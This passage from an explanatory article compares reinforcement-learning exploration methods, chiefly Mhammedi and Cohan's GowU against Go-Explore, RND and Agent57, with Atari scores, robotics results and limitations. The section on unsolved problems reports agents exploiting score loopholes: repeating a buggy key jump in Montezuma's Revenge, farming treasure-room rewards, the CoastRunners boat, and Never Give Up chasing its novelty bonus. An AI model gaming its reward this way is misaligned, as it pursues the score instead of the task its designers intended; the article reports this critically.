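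### From search to policy

The search produces a chain of saved states that leads to its highest score. Mhammedi and Cohan then use PPO to train a policy on the game's own rewards alone, starting near the end of the chain and moving backwards, much as Go-Explore does. They cut each chain into up to ten segments, each ending at a reward, and train on all of them at once. The starting point moves back when at least 20 per cent of attempts succeed. Once it reaches the beginning of the game, the policy has to succeed 95 per cent of the time.

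The next table gives average scores for three hard exploration games, with sticky actions in every final test. Mhammedi and Cohan took the scores for the other methods from earlier papers. They read the scores for BYOL-Explore with hindsight from a graph.

| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |
| MEME | 9,429 | 7,821 | 2,583 |
| BYOL-Explore with hindsight | about 14,500 | about 16,200 | about 2,300 |
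| Go-Explore, no game knowledge | 43,791 | 6,954 | 2,281 |
| GowU, search only | 98,249 | 54,440 | 5,012 |
| GowU, final policy | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |

GowU's final policies have by far the highest scores in this comparison. Even the worst of the ten training runs in Montezuma's Revenge averaged 130,501. Go-Explore with game knowledge still scores almost nine times as much as GowU in that game, but GowU nearly matches it in Pitfall! and comes close to the maximum score there.

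The search used 400 to 600 million frames per run, fewer than Go-Explore or the RND experiments. But each final policy learned from ten searches and then trained for another 15 to 20 billion frames, roughly ten times RND's total. The final scores therefore don't compare methods at an equal number of frames. The tests also cover only three Atari games, while Agent57 was tested on 57.

Mhammedi and Cohan's search uses some knowledge specific to Pitfall!, although they say they used no domain-specific knowledge. It counts any loss of points in that game as a death and stops the game's 20-minute clock by writing to the emulator's memory. Like Go-Explore, it needs to save and restore the game at any moment, but it doesn't need the game to be deterministic while it searches, as Go-Explore's main version does.

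The method also worked on four simulated robotics tasks, where the final policies took only camera images as input and succeeded 95 to 100 per cent of the time. In the three tasks that used a robotic hand, the search received an extra point the first time the hand touched the door handle, hammer or ball. The designers used this point to find good recordings and removed it before training the policies, which might otherwise have learned to touch the object and stop there.

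### What separation leaves unsolved

Keeping the bonus out of the final policy can't correct a fault in the game's own score. During their search, Mhammedi and Cohan found an unknown bug in Montezuma's Revenge. If the player jumps from a rope onto a skull's platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points. A key in the first room reappears after a while, so the search could repeat the jump forever without leaving the level. The researchers had to write a detector that treats the jump as a death. They also discard test games in which the policy keeps collecting 1,000-point rewards in a treasure room. As with the boat in CoastRunners, the score itself causes the behaviour, and a stronger search is more likely to find such loopholes.

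Novelty also still determines what the agent learns from. Mhammedi and Cohan acknowledge that RND's errors can stay high on random observations. A particle in front of a television with endless channels could keep winning ties, and every sixth step the method would move its whole group to the screen. Go-Explore could also fill its archive with pictures from the television. The search might then never find the reward that the final policy needs, even though that policy would not learn to watch the television.

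Never Give Up may have pursued its bonus instead of the task in Pitfall!. A single policy scored 15,200 without RND's part of the bonus and 9,400 with it, though both figures vary widely between runs. Badia and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: many rooms look alike, the on-screen clock makes old places look new, and RND agents tend to linger near danger.

Agent57 also keeps using its bonus-seeking policies throughout training, because half of the choices its bandit makes in that time are random, whereas PIES faded the bonus to zero and lost the ability to score. In an emulator, the lives these policies lose waste only computing time. GowU relies on failure even more, since it learns which branches to abandon by losing lives in them. A physical robot that explored this way would break things long before the researchers had a final policy to choose. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest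 that a future version of Go-Explore could collect many kinds of accident in simulation and use them to learn how to explore safely in the real world, but they have not tested the idea.
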